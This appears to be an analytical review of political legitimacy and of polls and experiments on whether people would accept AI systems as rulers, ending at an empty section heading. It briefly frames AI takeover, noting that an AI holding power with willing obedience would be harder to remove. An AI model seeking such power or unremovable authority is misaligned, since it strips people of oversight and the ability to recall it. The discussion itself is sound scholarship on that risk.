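# Public acceptance of non-human authority and the legitimacy of algorithmic rule

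## What legitimacy is and how acceptance is measured

Political legitimacy is a ruler's right to rule, or the belief of the ruled that the ruler has such a right. Philosophers and social scientists have long studied the legitimacy of kings, parliaments, occupying armies and central banks. More recently they have begun to study the legitimacy of machines, because computers now take part in decisions that officials once made alone. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that traffic lights long ago replaced policemen and that tax offices use software to choose whom to audit. Hardly anyone objects to traffic lights, but it is much less clear what else people would let machines decide, and whether they would accept an artificial intelligence (AI) as a ruler, meaning a system or group of systems that makes binding decisions for a society and that people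 cannot readily overrule.

Levi and Sacks (2007) argue in *Legitimating beliefs* that legitimacy makes governing easier, because a government that people obey willingly needs less coercion and monitoring. This matters for AI risk. An AI that had taken power and won that kind of obedience would be harder to remove, if only because fewer people would try.

### Belief and right

Descriptive legitimacy is people's belief that their ruler has the right to rule and that they ought to obey. Normative legitimacy is actually having that right, whatever anyone believes. Either can exist without the other. Propaganda may convince people that a usurper has the right to rule, and people may also reject a government that does have that right.

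Philosophers mostly care about the normative kind, and they disagree about where the right comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out the main answers. John Locke required the consent of the governed. Thomas Hobbes thought it enough that the sovereign protects people, which leaves almost no room between holding power effectively and holding it rightfully. Joseph Raz asks whether people act better on their own reasons by following the authority's orders. No survey can settle this dispute. Suppose that 90% of a country told pollsters that an AI had the right to govern them. Descriptive legitimacy would be very high, and the philosophers would still be arguing. (Even a follower of Locke might deny that answering a pollster amounts to consent.)

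The descriptive concept of legitimacy is also disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by the political theorist David Beetham, who held that power is legitimate when one can justify it in terms of people's beliefs, and not simply when people believe it is legitimate. People might think that rulers must win elections but, after ten prosperous years under an unelected AI, tell pollsters that it has every right to rule. The AI would pass a simple belief test but fail Beetham's, because its rule conflicts with a standard that the same people hold. Beetham's test is more useful here than a single poll figure because it gives a reason to expect the approval to be fragile.

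A machine's good behaviour also does not guarantee that people will believe it has a right to rule. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, distinguishes legitimacy from alignment, the technical work of making AI systems pursue the right goals safely, and argues that even "a perfectly benevolent AI" could face a legitimacy crisis. Abiri's main evidence is social media, where platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet publics still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules of speech. The example is a little less clear-cut than Abiri suggests, because most users complained about the platforms but stayed and followed the rules. Doubting a ruler's right to rule while still complying needs its own terms.

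### Weber's three grounds

Most of the vocabulary starts with the German sociologist Max Weber, who defined power in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922) as the probability that someone can carry out his will despite resistance. Authority is narrower and exists only where people treat a command as legitimate. Custom, affection and personal advantage help hold a regime together, but Weber thought they were too unreliable even in combination, and that a belief in legitimacy was normally needed too. He identified three grounds for this belief.

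Legal authority rests on the belief that the rules are valid and that the person giving orders holds office under them. A driver pays a parking fine because of the office held by the person who issued it, and has no duty to obey that person off duty. Traditional authority rests on the sanctity of long custom, which Weber (1919), in *Politics as a Vocation*, called the authority of the "eternal yesterday". The hereditary prince is the standard case. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to the exceptional qualities of one person, such as a prophet, a war hero or a great demagogue. Weber added that these types are rarely found in pure form.

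A newly installed AI could hardly appeal to tradition. It might claim legal authority if a parliament had given it an office by valid law. Charisma may fit an AI better than it first appears, because Weber describes the charismatic leader as someone whom followers credit with superhuman or at least exceptional powers, and he holds that only the followers' view counts.

Weber does not treat good results as a separate ground of legitimacy. He ties his rational type to the legality of rules, so a lawful government that solved no problems would still qualify, although Engel describes this type as government that solves real social problems. Results matter for charismatic authority, which a leader is likely to lose if he fails for long and, above all, if he brings his followers no benefit. Weber's example is the Chinese emperor, who might have to do public penance or even abdicate after a drought,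 a flood or a lost war.

Weber thought people obey rulers partly because they believe the rule is legitimate, but also out of opportunism or material interest, or because they are helpless and see no acceptable alternative. If a ruler's staff share his interests and his subjects are helpless enough, he can stop even pretending to his subjects that his rule is legitimate. He still needs the loyalty of his staff, which a ruler made of software might not need.

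### Input, throughput and output

A second set of terms comes from political scientists studying the European Union, which makes binding rules but doesn't much resemble a national democracy. *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf, 2003) distinguishes input legitimacy, or "government by the people", which comes from people's say in who rules and what they decide, from output legitimacy, or "government for the people", which comes from policies that solve common problems. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds throughput legitimacy, which comes from what happens inside government, between input and output. It depends on whether officials answer for their decisions, work efficiently, let citizens see what they are doing and listen to the groups affected.

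A town's new bus lane can have three kinds of legitimacy. It has input legitimacy if residents elected a council that promised it, throughput legitimacy if the council published its plans, heard the shopkeepers who objected and replied to them in writing, and output legitimacy if the buses run on time. Output legitimacy is also called performance legitimacy, and procedural legitimacy covers input and throughput together. Schmidt concedes that the boundaries between them are not always clear, for instance when a lobby group both voices demands and helps to draft the rules.

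Scharpf denies that, in constitutional democracies, strength in either input or output could fully make up for weakness in the other, which suggests that even an AI with superb output would need input. He also argues that the need for legitimacy grows with what is at stake. This matters a good deal for machines, because people who let a remote body set product standards may well object when it decides on their pensions. For decades few people questioned the European institutions, and Scharpf suggests that this was because their policies did not seem to affect interests that voters cared about. When the institutions moved into employment, social policy and security, their right to decide became a political issue.

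It is also hard to tell whether people who demand a say value it for itself or for the outcomes it brings. In a laboratory experiment by Engel and two co-authors, participants earned money at a tedious task and owed a 30% tax, which went to an organisation picked by chance from a list of ten unless participants paid a small amount for some influence over the choice. The more influence an arrangement gave them, the more they would pay for it and the more faithfully they paid the tax. Most participants also correctly expected others to vote for recipients that the participants themselves found acceptable, and the researchers concluded that participants sought influence mainly as a means to the outcome they wanted. If this holds outside the laboratory, people might give up their say to a ruler they trusted to produce the outcomes they wanted. However, the participants were mostly students choosing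 which organisation would receive a donation, so the result is only suggestive about government.

### One tax demand, several attitudes

Writers on this subject often treat trust, preference, acceptance, compliance and the felt duty to obey as near-synonyms. A tax demand illustrates the differences. The taxpayer trusts the tax office if she expects it to be honest and competent. She prefers it if she would choose it over the alternatives. She feels a duty to obey if she thinks the office has a right to her money and that she therefore ought to pay. She accepts the demand if she is willing to go along with it, whether or not she thinks it rightful. She complies if she pays, even if her only motive is fear of a penalty. Descriptive legitimacy consists of the felt duty to obey, which can exist with or without the others.

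People often accept an authority's right to act without trusting it. Afrobarometer's *São Toméans support taxation but don't trust tax officials* (2019) reports a 2018 survey in São Tomé and Príncipe in which 87% agreed that the tax authorities always have the right to make people pay, while 26% trusted tax officials. At least 61% therefore granted the right without expressing trust. A smaller share, 67%, said they would never refuse to pay as a way of showing dissatisfaction with the government's performance, so some who accept the right in general seem to have reservations in practice. The gap is narrower across 34 African countries, where Afrobarometer's *Less legitimacy, more avoidance mark Africans' views on taxation* (2022) puts belief in the right to tax at 61% and trust in the tax office at 41%.

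Preference is also distinct from legitimacy, since people can want a tax gone and still think they are obliged to pay it. allAfrica's *Ugandans Support Higher Taxes for Specific Causes* (2026) reports a survey in which 66% of Ugandans said that the authorities always have the right to make people pay taxes, while 48% thought that the government could fund the country's development from other sources without taxing people at all. At least 14% must have held both views.

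People can comply with a system they do not accept. *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) gives an example from Australia in the 1970s, when employees whose estimated tax was taken directly from their wages protested against a system that let the well-off evade theirs easily. The employees had little choice but to pay, so the revenue from their wages would not have shown that they did not accept the arrangement.

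### What polls and experiments measure

Pollsters can ask about trust, preference and felt obligation. Levi and colleagues used 2005 Afrobarometer interviews with more than 23,000 people in 18 countries, and measured felt obligation by whether respondents agreed that "the tax department always has the right to make people pay taxes". They estimated a 74% probability that the average respondent would agree. The measure is reasonable but loose, since someone can accept the department's right over people in general and still cheat on their own return. Levi and colleagues model felt obligation as a cause of actual compliance, but say they have no data on compliance. Polls about AI rulers are weaker still, because respondents have never lived under one and can only guess how they would react.

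In a vignette experiment, researchers give people a short fictional story and vary one detail at random. Half might read that a bank clerk refused a loan, and half that a computer did. Readers then rate how fair or acceptable the refusal was. Because the stories are assigned at random, any difference in average ratings beyond sampling error must come from whether the clerk or the computer made the decision. The method is good at finding causes, but it measures stated acceptance among people who were not actually refused a loan.

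Behavioural experiments put money or effort at stake and record whether people pay, follow an instruction, or hand a decision to a machine. They measure compliance and, where participants have a choice, preference. They reveal less about motives. The tax experiment that Engel describes would have seemed to prove that people value participation if the researchers had not also asked them what they expected others to choose.

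Stated attitudes have not been shown to predict conduct well. *Research on police legitimacy*, a review of a field with many attitude studies, calls the evidence linking attitudes to behaviour weak. *From Judgment to Action* (2026) similarly criticises research on legitimacy as perception for mostly assuming that people act on their judgements. *The Behavioral Implications of Individual Legitimacy Judgments* tries to address this with three experiments in which participants faced real incentives, and it separates two beliefs that earlier measures combined. Propriety is a person's own view that an institution is appropriate, and validity is the belief that people generally treat it as appropriate. Someone may privately reject a ruler but still obey because everyone else seems to. A poll majority for or against government by AI would therefore not predict whether people would obey it or revolt.

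### Five degrees of machine authority

What the machine is allowed to do also matters a great deal. Abiri writes that AI systems "already govern", and lists systems that rank speech, filter applicants, triage claims, recommend, flag and withhold. These are very different powers, and a rough scale follows.

1. Advising: a person consults the machine and decides for herself, as when a voter asks a language model which party is closest to her views.
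2. Assisting a human who decides: software flags suspicious tax returns, and an inspector chooses which to audit.
3. Applying rules to cases: the machine itself decides, under rules that people wrote, as a traffic light does, or a program that grants and refuses benefits.
4. Making the rules: the machine sets the tax rate or the conditions for the benefit, and people can still change its rules or take the power back.
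5. Ruling without recall: the machine makes and applies the rules, and people cannot readily overrule or remove it.

Delegation means letting an AI make the decision. On the scale, it begins with an AI applying rules and ends with an AI ruler.

Most of the evidence concerns machines that advise, assist or apply rules. Conclusions about machines that make the rules, or whose authority cannot be revoked, are extrapolated from it, and there are at least two reasons to be wary of them. One is Scharpf's point that the stakes differ, since a ruler affects life, liberty and property in a way that a traffic light does not. The other is that the evidence comes from settings where authority can be revoked. Independent central banks are a fair human parallel to a machine that makes rules, and Scharpf observes that legislatures can generally reverse the banks' choices or revoke their independence by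 ordinary law. The European Central Bank is more insulated, but member states can still change its mandate by unanimously amending the treaties it rests on. Participants who accept a computer's verdict in an experiment also know that a manager, a court or a parliament could overturn such a verdict in real life, and an experimenter cannot easily take that knowledge away.

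## What people say in polls about being governed by AI

Pollsters have asked people about government by AI since at least 2019, and the share in favour has ranged from under 4% to 75%. Some of that spread reflects differences between countries, but a good deal of it comes from the questions, which describe very different arrangements. Some pollsters ask about an AI that helps members of parliament, others about an AI that takes over some of their seats or makes most public policy. Pollsters don't mention in any of the questions below that people would be unable to take the power back, so the questions describe something milder than an AI ruler, and the answers probably overstate how many people would accept one.

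### Two European polls

The earliest of these figures comes from *European Tech Insights 2019*, by the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain. In January 2019 the Center asked 2,576 adults in eight European countries how they felt about "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country". A quarter were somewhat or totally in favour. The Center drew the respondents from a SurveyMonkey online panel, which paid them small sums, and selected them to be representative by age and gender.

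The country results don't quite fit that headline. They range from 19% in Portugal to 43% in the Netherlands and average 29%, and only Portugal is below 25%. The Center doesn't explain the gap, but it may have excluded people who gave no answer from only one of the two calculations (14% gave no answer to another question in the same survey). It also claims a 3% margin of error for a target of 300 responses per country, when the usual formula gives nearly 6 points. A safer summary is that between a quarter and a third of respondents liked the idea.

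In 2021 the Center asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about having fewer members of their national parliament and giving the freed seats to an AI with access to their data, NBC Washington reported. IE University announced that 51% of Europeans were in favour, under a headline about replacing "national MPs with robots". Support appeared to have doubled in two years, but the earlier survey had asked a different question.

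It probably hadn't. König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, points out that the question rolls two proposals into one. Someone who wants a smaller parliament, perhaps out of discontent with politics, may say yes without caring much who gets the empty seats. The results by country, most of which appear in The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI* (2021), give this suspicion some support. (The 2021 figures for Germany and the Netherlands are the share left after subtracting opponents.)

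| Country | 2019: let an AI make important national decisions | 2021: fewer parliamentarians, with their seats going to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 43% | 44% |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 31% |
| Germany | 31% | 46% |
| Italy | 28% | 59% |
| Spain | 26% | 66% |

The change of question is a likelier explanation than a general warming to AI, which should have raised support more or less everywhere. Support hardly moved in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, but it rose by 40 points in Spain, which would be a remarkably large change of opinion in two years. Cutting parliament was already popular in Italy, where voters had approved a reduction of about a third by more than two to one in September 2020.

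In the 2021 results, only a third of Europeans preferred an AI to a civil servant for deciding their welfare payments or approving a work visa, yet 51% seemed to want an AI in parliament. This is odd because when researchers ask about several levels of authority in the same format, support falls as the authority rises. The 51% is therefore poor evidence that half of Europe wanted an AI to legislate. Outside Europe, the parliament question drew 75% support in China and 60% opposition in the United States.

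Both polls are dated, since people answered them before they had much experience of capable chatbots. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) reports a newer survey, from October 2025, in which 3,010 adults in ten European countries chose between "a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes" and a flawless AI boss. Overall, 90.3% chose the human, and at least 84% did in every country. A boss is very different from a ruler, and respondents may not have believed that an AI could be flawless. Still, if about half the public was ready for AI legislators in 2021, more than a tenth might have been expected to choose the AI boss.

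### Young American voters

Rasmussen Reports went further in a recent American poll, asking about an AI that would make most policy. Its *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* gives the result of the telephone and online survey, sponsored by the Heartland Institute, a free-market advocacy group. According to The Washington Times (2025), Rasmussen surveyed 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 between 31 October and 2 November 2025, with a margin of error of 3 points.

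In the full results from Rasmussen Reports (2025), 41% were in support (20% strongly, 21% somewhat) and 49% were opposed (34% strongly, 15% somewhat), with 10% unsure. The Washington Times mentions observers who said at least six in ten were opposed, but opposition on this question reaches only 59% even if the unsure are counted as opponents.

The wording is a bigger problem. Rasmussen first told respondents that progress in AI had led some to suggest a more influential role for it in society, and that many Americans were dissatisfied with how well federal and state politicians, officials and agencies did their jobs. It then asked whether, if AI continued to improve, they would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI have "the authority to control the majority of public policy decisions". Respondents therefore got a reason to be unhappy with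 human government and a hint that AI would get better, but no mention of what might go wrong. The Washington Times quoted the question without this introduction.

Measuring how much the introduction added would require asking a random half of the sample the question without it and comparing the answers. Without that comparison, the introduction could have added two points or fifteen. The wording was deliberate, since the next question from Rasmussen Reports (2025) also opens with a statement about what dissatisfies many Americans.

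Two other results suggest that respondents were expressing a general mood. Thirty-six percent would let an AI determine the rights of individuals and families, and 35% would give it control of the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths in war. Support for AI control of the military was only six points lower than support for AI control of ordinary policy. People who had thought hard about each proposal would probably have differed more in their support for them. Heartland's spokesman, Donald Kendal, also read the poll as a sign that young voters feel failed by the current system and are turning to "someone or something" that promises solutions.

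A poll of American adults of all ages points the other way. The Associated Press and NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, published it in September 2026, when the leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many said the same of protecting the workforce. Respondents could call as many goals important as they liked, so they did not have to weigh human control against better government. Even so, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly, which suggests little appetite for replacing legislators with AI.

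The two American results don't necessarily conflict, because a young voter could want an AI to make most policy and also want people to be able to switch it off. On the scale set out earlier, that voter supports delegating rule-making to an AI but rejects an AI ruler, since people would keep the power to take its authority back.

### Helping legislators or replacing them

Academic surveys separate these arrangements better. For *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) surveyed people from the YouGov panel in the United Kingdom and the Rakuten Insight panel in Japan in November 2024. They asked people to think about the advance of AI over the next few years and then rate their support for two uses of it, from 1 (no support at all) to 5 (complete support): "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" and "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians".

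Respondents in both Britain and Japan gave average ratings below 3, the middle of the scale, to AI that helps legislators and to AI that replaces them. The 990 British respondents averaged 2.12 for help and 1.40 for replacement. Nearly four in five of them gave replacement the lowest rating, and almost half gave help the lowest rating. The 2,117 Japanese respondents gave higher averages, 2.48 for help and 2.21 for replacement. The gap between the two uses was about a quarter of a point in Japan and nearly three quarters in Britain. Acceptance in Japan was still not high, since most of the ratings of replacement there were negative.

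These averages exclude anyone who answered "Don't know" or skipped a question needed for the analysis, which removed a quarter of the original British sample and about a fifth of the Japanese one. That is a large loss for a subject many people have never considered. The results reflect people with opinions and give little indication of what the rest would come to think if AI rule ever became real.

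König had used almost the same two items in Germany, as part of a graded set of six. The 1,115 respondents, aged 18 to 74, came from an online panel and first read a short description of AI with some real applications. They then rated AI that handles routine administrative tasks, handles complex ones, informs political decisions in ministries, assists members of parliament, makes decisions in place of politicians, and competes in elections. Only routine administration scored above the midpoint. Support for the last two was very low, though about a tenth of respondents gave ratings of 3 or more on average. König concludes that the willingness to be governed by AI looked exaggerated once the question no longer included a smaller parliament.

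The order of the items is more robust than their absolute ratings, since a 2 out of 5 might mean lukewarm support in one country and polite refusal in another. People who rate everything low still have to decide which uses they dislike most, and on average they dislike AI more as its authority grows.

### Trusting a chatbot without letting it decide

The most puzzling results come from the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public views on AI through recurring online surveys called Global Dialogues. Participants answer questions and also vote on one another's answers. The project published three figures in 2026 that seem to pull in different directions:

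- 58% trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives.
- 36.6% agree that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their representatives.
- 3.7% would most like an AI to decide community matters for them.

A newspaper could build a headline about machine rule on the first figure and a headline about its rejection on the third.

These answers may come from different people, so they don't show that one group of respondents trusted chatbots and then refused to obey them. The 3.7% comes from Round 9 of the survey, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. The 58% comes from a report on seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* quotes it from that report without identifying the round. The 36.6% appears in the project's article on Round 9, but a rounded 37% also appears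 beside the 58% in the earlier passage, so the project may have carried the figure over.

Even if a single sample had given all three answers, they would not contradict each other. The 58% figure compares chatbots with elected representatives, who are not widely trusted. CleanTechnica cites a Pew Research Center finding that only 17% of Americans trust their government to do what is right. A voter who would rate her representative two out of ten for trustworthiness and her chatbot four belongs to the 58%, but she doesn't trust either very much. When the project asked about other authorities, people trusted family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots, and civil servants, corporations and faith leaders less.

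She may also trust the two for different things. A chatbot usually explains things, patiently and at any hour, while politicians often seem distant and self-interested, as Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told Bloomberg. Someone can trust a chatbot to explain how a property tax works without thinking it should set the tax or feeling a duty to obey it.

The 36.6% who agreed that an AI could make better decisions were judging its ability. Their answer goes a step beyond trust, because it comes close to saying that an AI would be good at governing. But someone can agree that an AI "could" do this while doubting that any existing AI would, or without wanting to let it try. People also tend to agree with the statements they are shown in polls. And better decisions are only one thing that people might want from government. In another question, respondents had to suppose that AI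 decides more accurately than humans, and 65.8% still said that it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

The 3.7% comes from a different type of question altogether. Respondents picked the way in which they would most like community decisions to happen, and one of the options was an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide for themselves. That option won 49.7%. Only 8.4% wanted a human to decide on their behalf. The low figure for AI therefore owes a lot to the fact that hardly anyone wanted to hand over the decision to anyone. Of the 12.1% who did want to hand it over, about three in ten chose the AI, which is not far from the 36.6% who thought that an AI could outperform their representatives. (This comparison rests on roughly 40 people who chose the AI, so it is no more than suggestive.)

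Suppose that the 36.6% who thought the AI would decide better and the 3.7% who wanted it to decide come from the same group of respondents. Even if everyone who wanted the AI to decide also thought it would decide better, nine in ten of those who believed in its ability preferred some other arrangement. Believing that the AI was more competent wasn't enough to make them want it to decide, at least when they could keep the decision for themselves.

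That last condition weakens the 3.7% as evidence about AI rulers. People in a village or a neighbourhood might be able to decide together with an AI's help, but in a country of 60 million, somebody else makes nearly all the decisions, and a citizen's practical choice is between decision-makers. The question about community decisions lets people avoid that choice, while the question about representatives comes closer to it. Support for AI in national government, among people like these, could therefore be well above 3.7%. It could also be well below 36.6%, since agreeing that an AI could do better is a smaller commitment than voting to install one.

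The project describes its results as a preference for "democratic empowerment" over "democratic surrender". These labels are rather loaded, and some of the results don't fit them neatly. A third of respondents (33.0%) would rather have an AI apply existing rules and reach an answer quickly than sit through a longer in-person meeting. This is also delegation, though a modest form, and it is nine times as popular as letting an AI decide community matters in general. Some would also be comfortable with an AI doing part of a citizen's work: 30.6% if it generated their arguments, 26.6% if it represented them, and 9.5% if it attended a meeting in their place. People seem to object less to an AI that applies known rules or speaks for them than to one that makes its own decisions.

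People often prefer AI to humans when the job is only to assist. For decisions about how to spend local taxes or resources, 47.8% of respondents picked AI assistance and 28.0% picked human assistance. For rules about online content, the figures were 40.9% and 22.2%. Results like these are easy to misread as support for government by AI. CleanTechnica's writer first took them to mean that people want an AI agent to set tax policy, then added that respondents were strongly against letting AI decide on their behalf.

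None of these percentages represents the world's population. The project recruits participants online through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and 67% of those in Round 9 were under 35. They were also unusually urban and digitally engaged. The project's report describes the sample as representative of the globe, but its notes on Round 9 say the survey is not a nationally representative poll. Such participants may be keener on AI than the average person, in which case 58% is too high for the general public and even 3.7% may be. Polls differ on the effect of age, though. Younger people were keener on AI in the Japanese survey, but in the AP-NORC poll, Americans under 30 were more worried about it than those over 60.

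### How much of the support is distrust of politicians

Much of the commentary on these polls attributes support for AI government to dislike of the existing government. The Center for the Governance of Change gave this explanation in 2019, as did Kendal in 2025. If they are right, the polls mostly measure what people think of politicians, and an AI government would start with a good deal of support it hadn't earned.

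The best evidence for this comes from an experiment. For *Ad Machina*, researchers asked about 2,500 Americans in the summer of 2024 whether they would support letting an AI set the base interest rate of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Jerome Powell then chaired the bank. Donald Trump, a Republican, had first appointed him, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him. The researchers could therefore truthfully tell a respondent either that a president of her own party had appointed Powell or that a president of the other party had. Support for handing the decision to an AI was higher among those who read that the other party's president had appointed him. Among people whose perception of Powell actually changed because of what they read, the researchers put the increase at over 45%. (That figure is larger than the average difference between the groups, because it sets aside the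 people whom the information left unmoved.)

Powell's record, the interest rate and the AI were the same for everybody, so only the partisan label can explain why support for the AI went up. The label made Powell look worse, which made the AI more appealing by comparison. However, a central banker is an unelected expert, so respondents were choosing between two decision-makers nobody had voted for. Setting an interest rate also looks more like a calculation than most political decisions do. It is unclear whether Americans would let an AI decide abortion law or immigration policy on the same grounds.

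Support of this type would also shift with elections. Voters whose party was out of power would find AI rule more appealing, and would presumably cool towards it after their party won. An AI that took over would replace the rival politicians who had made it look attractive, and people would start to judge it on its own merits.

In the Rasmussen poll, 55% of young conservatives were in favour of replacing human lawmakers, against 45% of moderates and 28% of liberals, according to the Washington Times. This is hard to explain as opposition to the party in power, because Republicans held the White House in the autumn of 2025. Kendal's explanation is that conservatives are more cynical about institutions in general. That may be so, and an introduction about ineffective officials and agencies would have been well suited to bring out that cynicism. In Britain, right-leaning respondents were also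 more favourable to AI than left-leaning ones, a few months after a Labour government had taken office. This could be partisanship, or the British right may simply like AI more. In Japan, Pickering and colleagues found no significant link with ideology.

Some people may dislike politics itself, whichever party governs. In their classic account of this attitude, *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued that many Americans do not want a greater say in government. These people dislike debate, suspect politicians of serving themselves, and would be happy for capable people with nothing to gain to run things out of sight. König, summarizing later research, puts the share of such "stealth democrats" at a quarter to a third in Finland and more than a third in Spain and the United Kingdom.

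Hardly anyone in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey wanted a human or an AI to decide for them, which is not what one would expect if a third of people longed to leave government to others. An AI might look like the ideal ruler to these "stealth democrats", since it has no seat to defend and no relatives who want contracts. Nearly half of respondents (48.7%) said a main obstacle to having a say was that their view would not change anything, and 77.2% said they would be more likely to take part if an AI sent them a report on how a decision affected their household. But that is easy to say in a survey, and Hibbing and Theiss-Morse might well reply that the true test is how many people attend meetings.

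König comes closest to testing which part of this attitude matters. Stealth democracy mixes a wish to leave politics to others, a liking for experts and a dislike of politicians, and he measured attitudes of these kinds separately. He asked respondents how far they endorsed five ideas of democracy:

- Liberal democracy, in which many views compete and people can keep contesting decisions.
- Technocracy, in which experts find the best policy.
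- Populism, in which politics carries out the single true will of the people.
- Post-democracy, in which citizens leave professional politicians to get on with it.
- Majoritarian relativism, in which all views are equally valid and government should deliver whatever most people currently want.

These ideas made little difference to what people thought of AI in administration or AI that assists political decisions, but they mattered when the AI replaced politicians. Supporters of liberal democracy and populists were then more hostile to it, while supporters of post-democracy and majoritarian relativism were more favourable. Support for technocracy had no clear link with support for AI, although several theorists had assumed that the two go together. König suggests that people who want experts in charge are thinking of human experts.

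Two stealth democracy attitudes, the wish to be left alone by politics and the view that a government is fine if it delivers, seem to go with openness to being governed by AI, but a liking for experts does not. This is mildly encouraging for the prospect of AI winning acceptance through good results, because people who judge governments mostly by results are more open to it. In Germany, however, they were not enough to raise average support for replacing politicians above "very low".

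Discontent with politicians explained even less of the support for AI. König included satisfaction with democracy, trust in institutions and a measure of alienation from politics. Only satisfaction with democracy had a statistically significant link with support for AI that replaces politicians, with more satisfied people supporting it less. Trust in institutions showed a similar link when he analysed it alone. Both links run in the direction the distrust theory predicts, but König calls the evidence weak. He thinks a loss of faith in politics is very unlikely to lead Germans to call for rule by AI, when they might just as well demand more referendums.

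In the United Kingdom and Japan, by contrast, people who trusted their government were mostly more willing to let it use AI. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) found that trust in government consistently predicted acceptance of AI in public administration. The same researchers' parliamentary survey gave a similar result for AI that helps legislators.

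These findings are consistent with the American experiment if we consider who would control the AI. When a ministry uses software to process benefit claims, it still chooses the software and answers for its mistakes. A citizen who thinks the ministry is incompetent or corrupt therefore has good reason to expect the same of its software. The same would apply to Albania's AI minister, which a human government introduced. Distrust of officials should increase support for AI only when the AI would replace those officials.

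The evidence on that second case is mixed. In Britain, trust in government had no significant link with support for AI replacing politicians. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were also more supportive of letting AI take decisions for its politicians. In Germany, König found a slightly negative link. All of these effects are small. Pickering and colleagues estimate that in Japan, moving from the lowest to the highest of seven levels of trust raises support by about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, and by less than 0.2 after accounting for general attitudes to AI.

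These findings may conflict partly because distrust has two opposite effects. It makes alternatives to the present rulers more attractive, but people who distrust politicians often distrust other powerful bodies too, including those that would build and install the AI. In an ordinary survey these effects can cancel out. The Federal Reserve experiment changed how people saw one official without changing their general outlook, which would explain why it found an effect where the surveys found little. If this is right, distrust of particular rulers raises support for AI, but a generally distrustful temperament does not.

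General attitudes to AI predict support for AI in government better than political discontent does. In Britain, the model initially explained 10% of the variation in support for AI that helps legislators and 5% for AI that replaces them. Adding three questions about whether AI is scary, whether it is beneficial and whether respondents know how it can help them raised those figures to 27% and 13%. In Germany too, optimism about AI was by far the best predictor of support for the milder uses, and König infers that good experiences with commercial AI could make people more open to AI in government. But optimism was less than half as strong a predictor of support for replacing politicians with AI, and all his measures together explained only about 16% of the variation in that support.

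## When people prefer a machine's judgement to a human's

Psychologists were studying how people choose between human and machine judgement well before pollsters asked about AI legislators. In their experiments, people forecast sales, pick films or take medical advice, so dislike of politicians can hardly affect their choices. This makes the results a useful baseline for attitudes to algorithmic rule. Some researchers found algorithm aversion, in which people prefer a human's judgement even when the machine's is as good or better. Others found algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer the machine's judgement.

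### Three early papers

Statistical formulas usually forecast better than people do, yet people often choose a human forecaster. To find out why, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies in which participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, a human make them, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human.

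Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing each make the same mistake. One proposed reason, which Li, Lai and Wang (2025) describe in *From Tools to Agents*, is that people think algorithms err systematically and humans err at random, so they believe a human might get the next forecast exactly right. If the finding carries over to government, a good record may win people over more slowly than expected, because even an excellent AI finance minister would sometimes get the growth forecast wrong in public.

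Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported nearly the opposite. In their experiments people made an estimate, received advice, and then estimated again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

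Someone who first guesses 160, receives advice of 180 and settles on 170 has moved halfway, so the advice has a weight of 0.5. Participants gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, both when estimating something they could see and when forecasting the popularity of songs or romantic attraction.

The participants in the two papers did different tasks, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. In the 2019 experiments they took advice and gave the final answer themselves, while in 2015 they had to stake their bonus on one forecaster. Many of the 2015 participants had also seen the algorithm make mistakes. In several of the 2015 studies the human forecaster was the participant, and Logg and colleagues found that appreciation of algorithms waned when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. It also waned among professionals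 with forecasting experience, who relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. An AI brought into a ministry might therefore meet more resistance from the officials than from the public.

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) argued in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* that people's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the task. Across four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 participants and two online field studies with over 56,000, people relied on algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective than for tasks that seemed objective. People's view of a task was fairly easy to change, and they trusted an algorithm more once the task seemed more objective. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, cite this work for the idea that people doubt an algorithm can handle unique circumstances.

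Romantic attraction doesn't fit this explanation well, since few things seem more subjective, yet people still preferred the algorithm's advice about it. One possible reason, reported in Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation*, is that people may welcome algorithms in decisions about others but avoid them in decisions about themselves, because other people's affairs feel more distant. A citizen might then be much happier for a machine to assess her neighbour's taxes than her own.

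### How large the preference is

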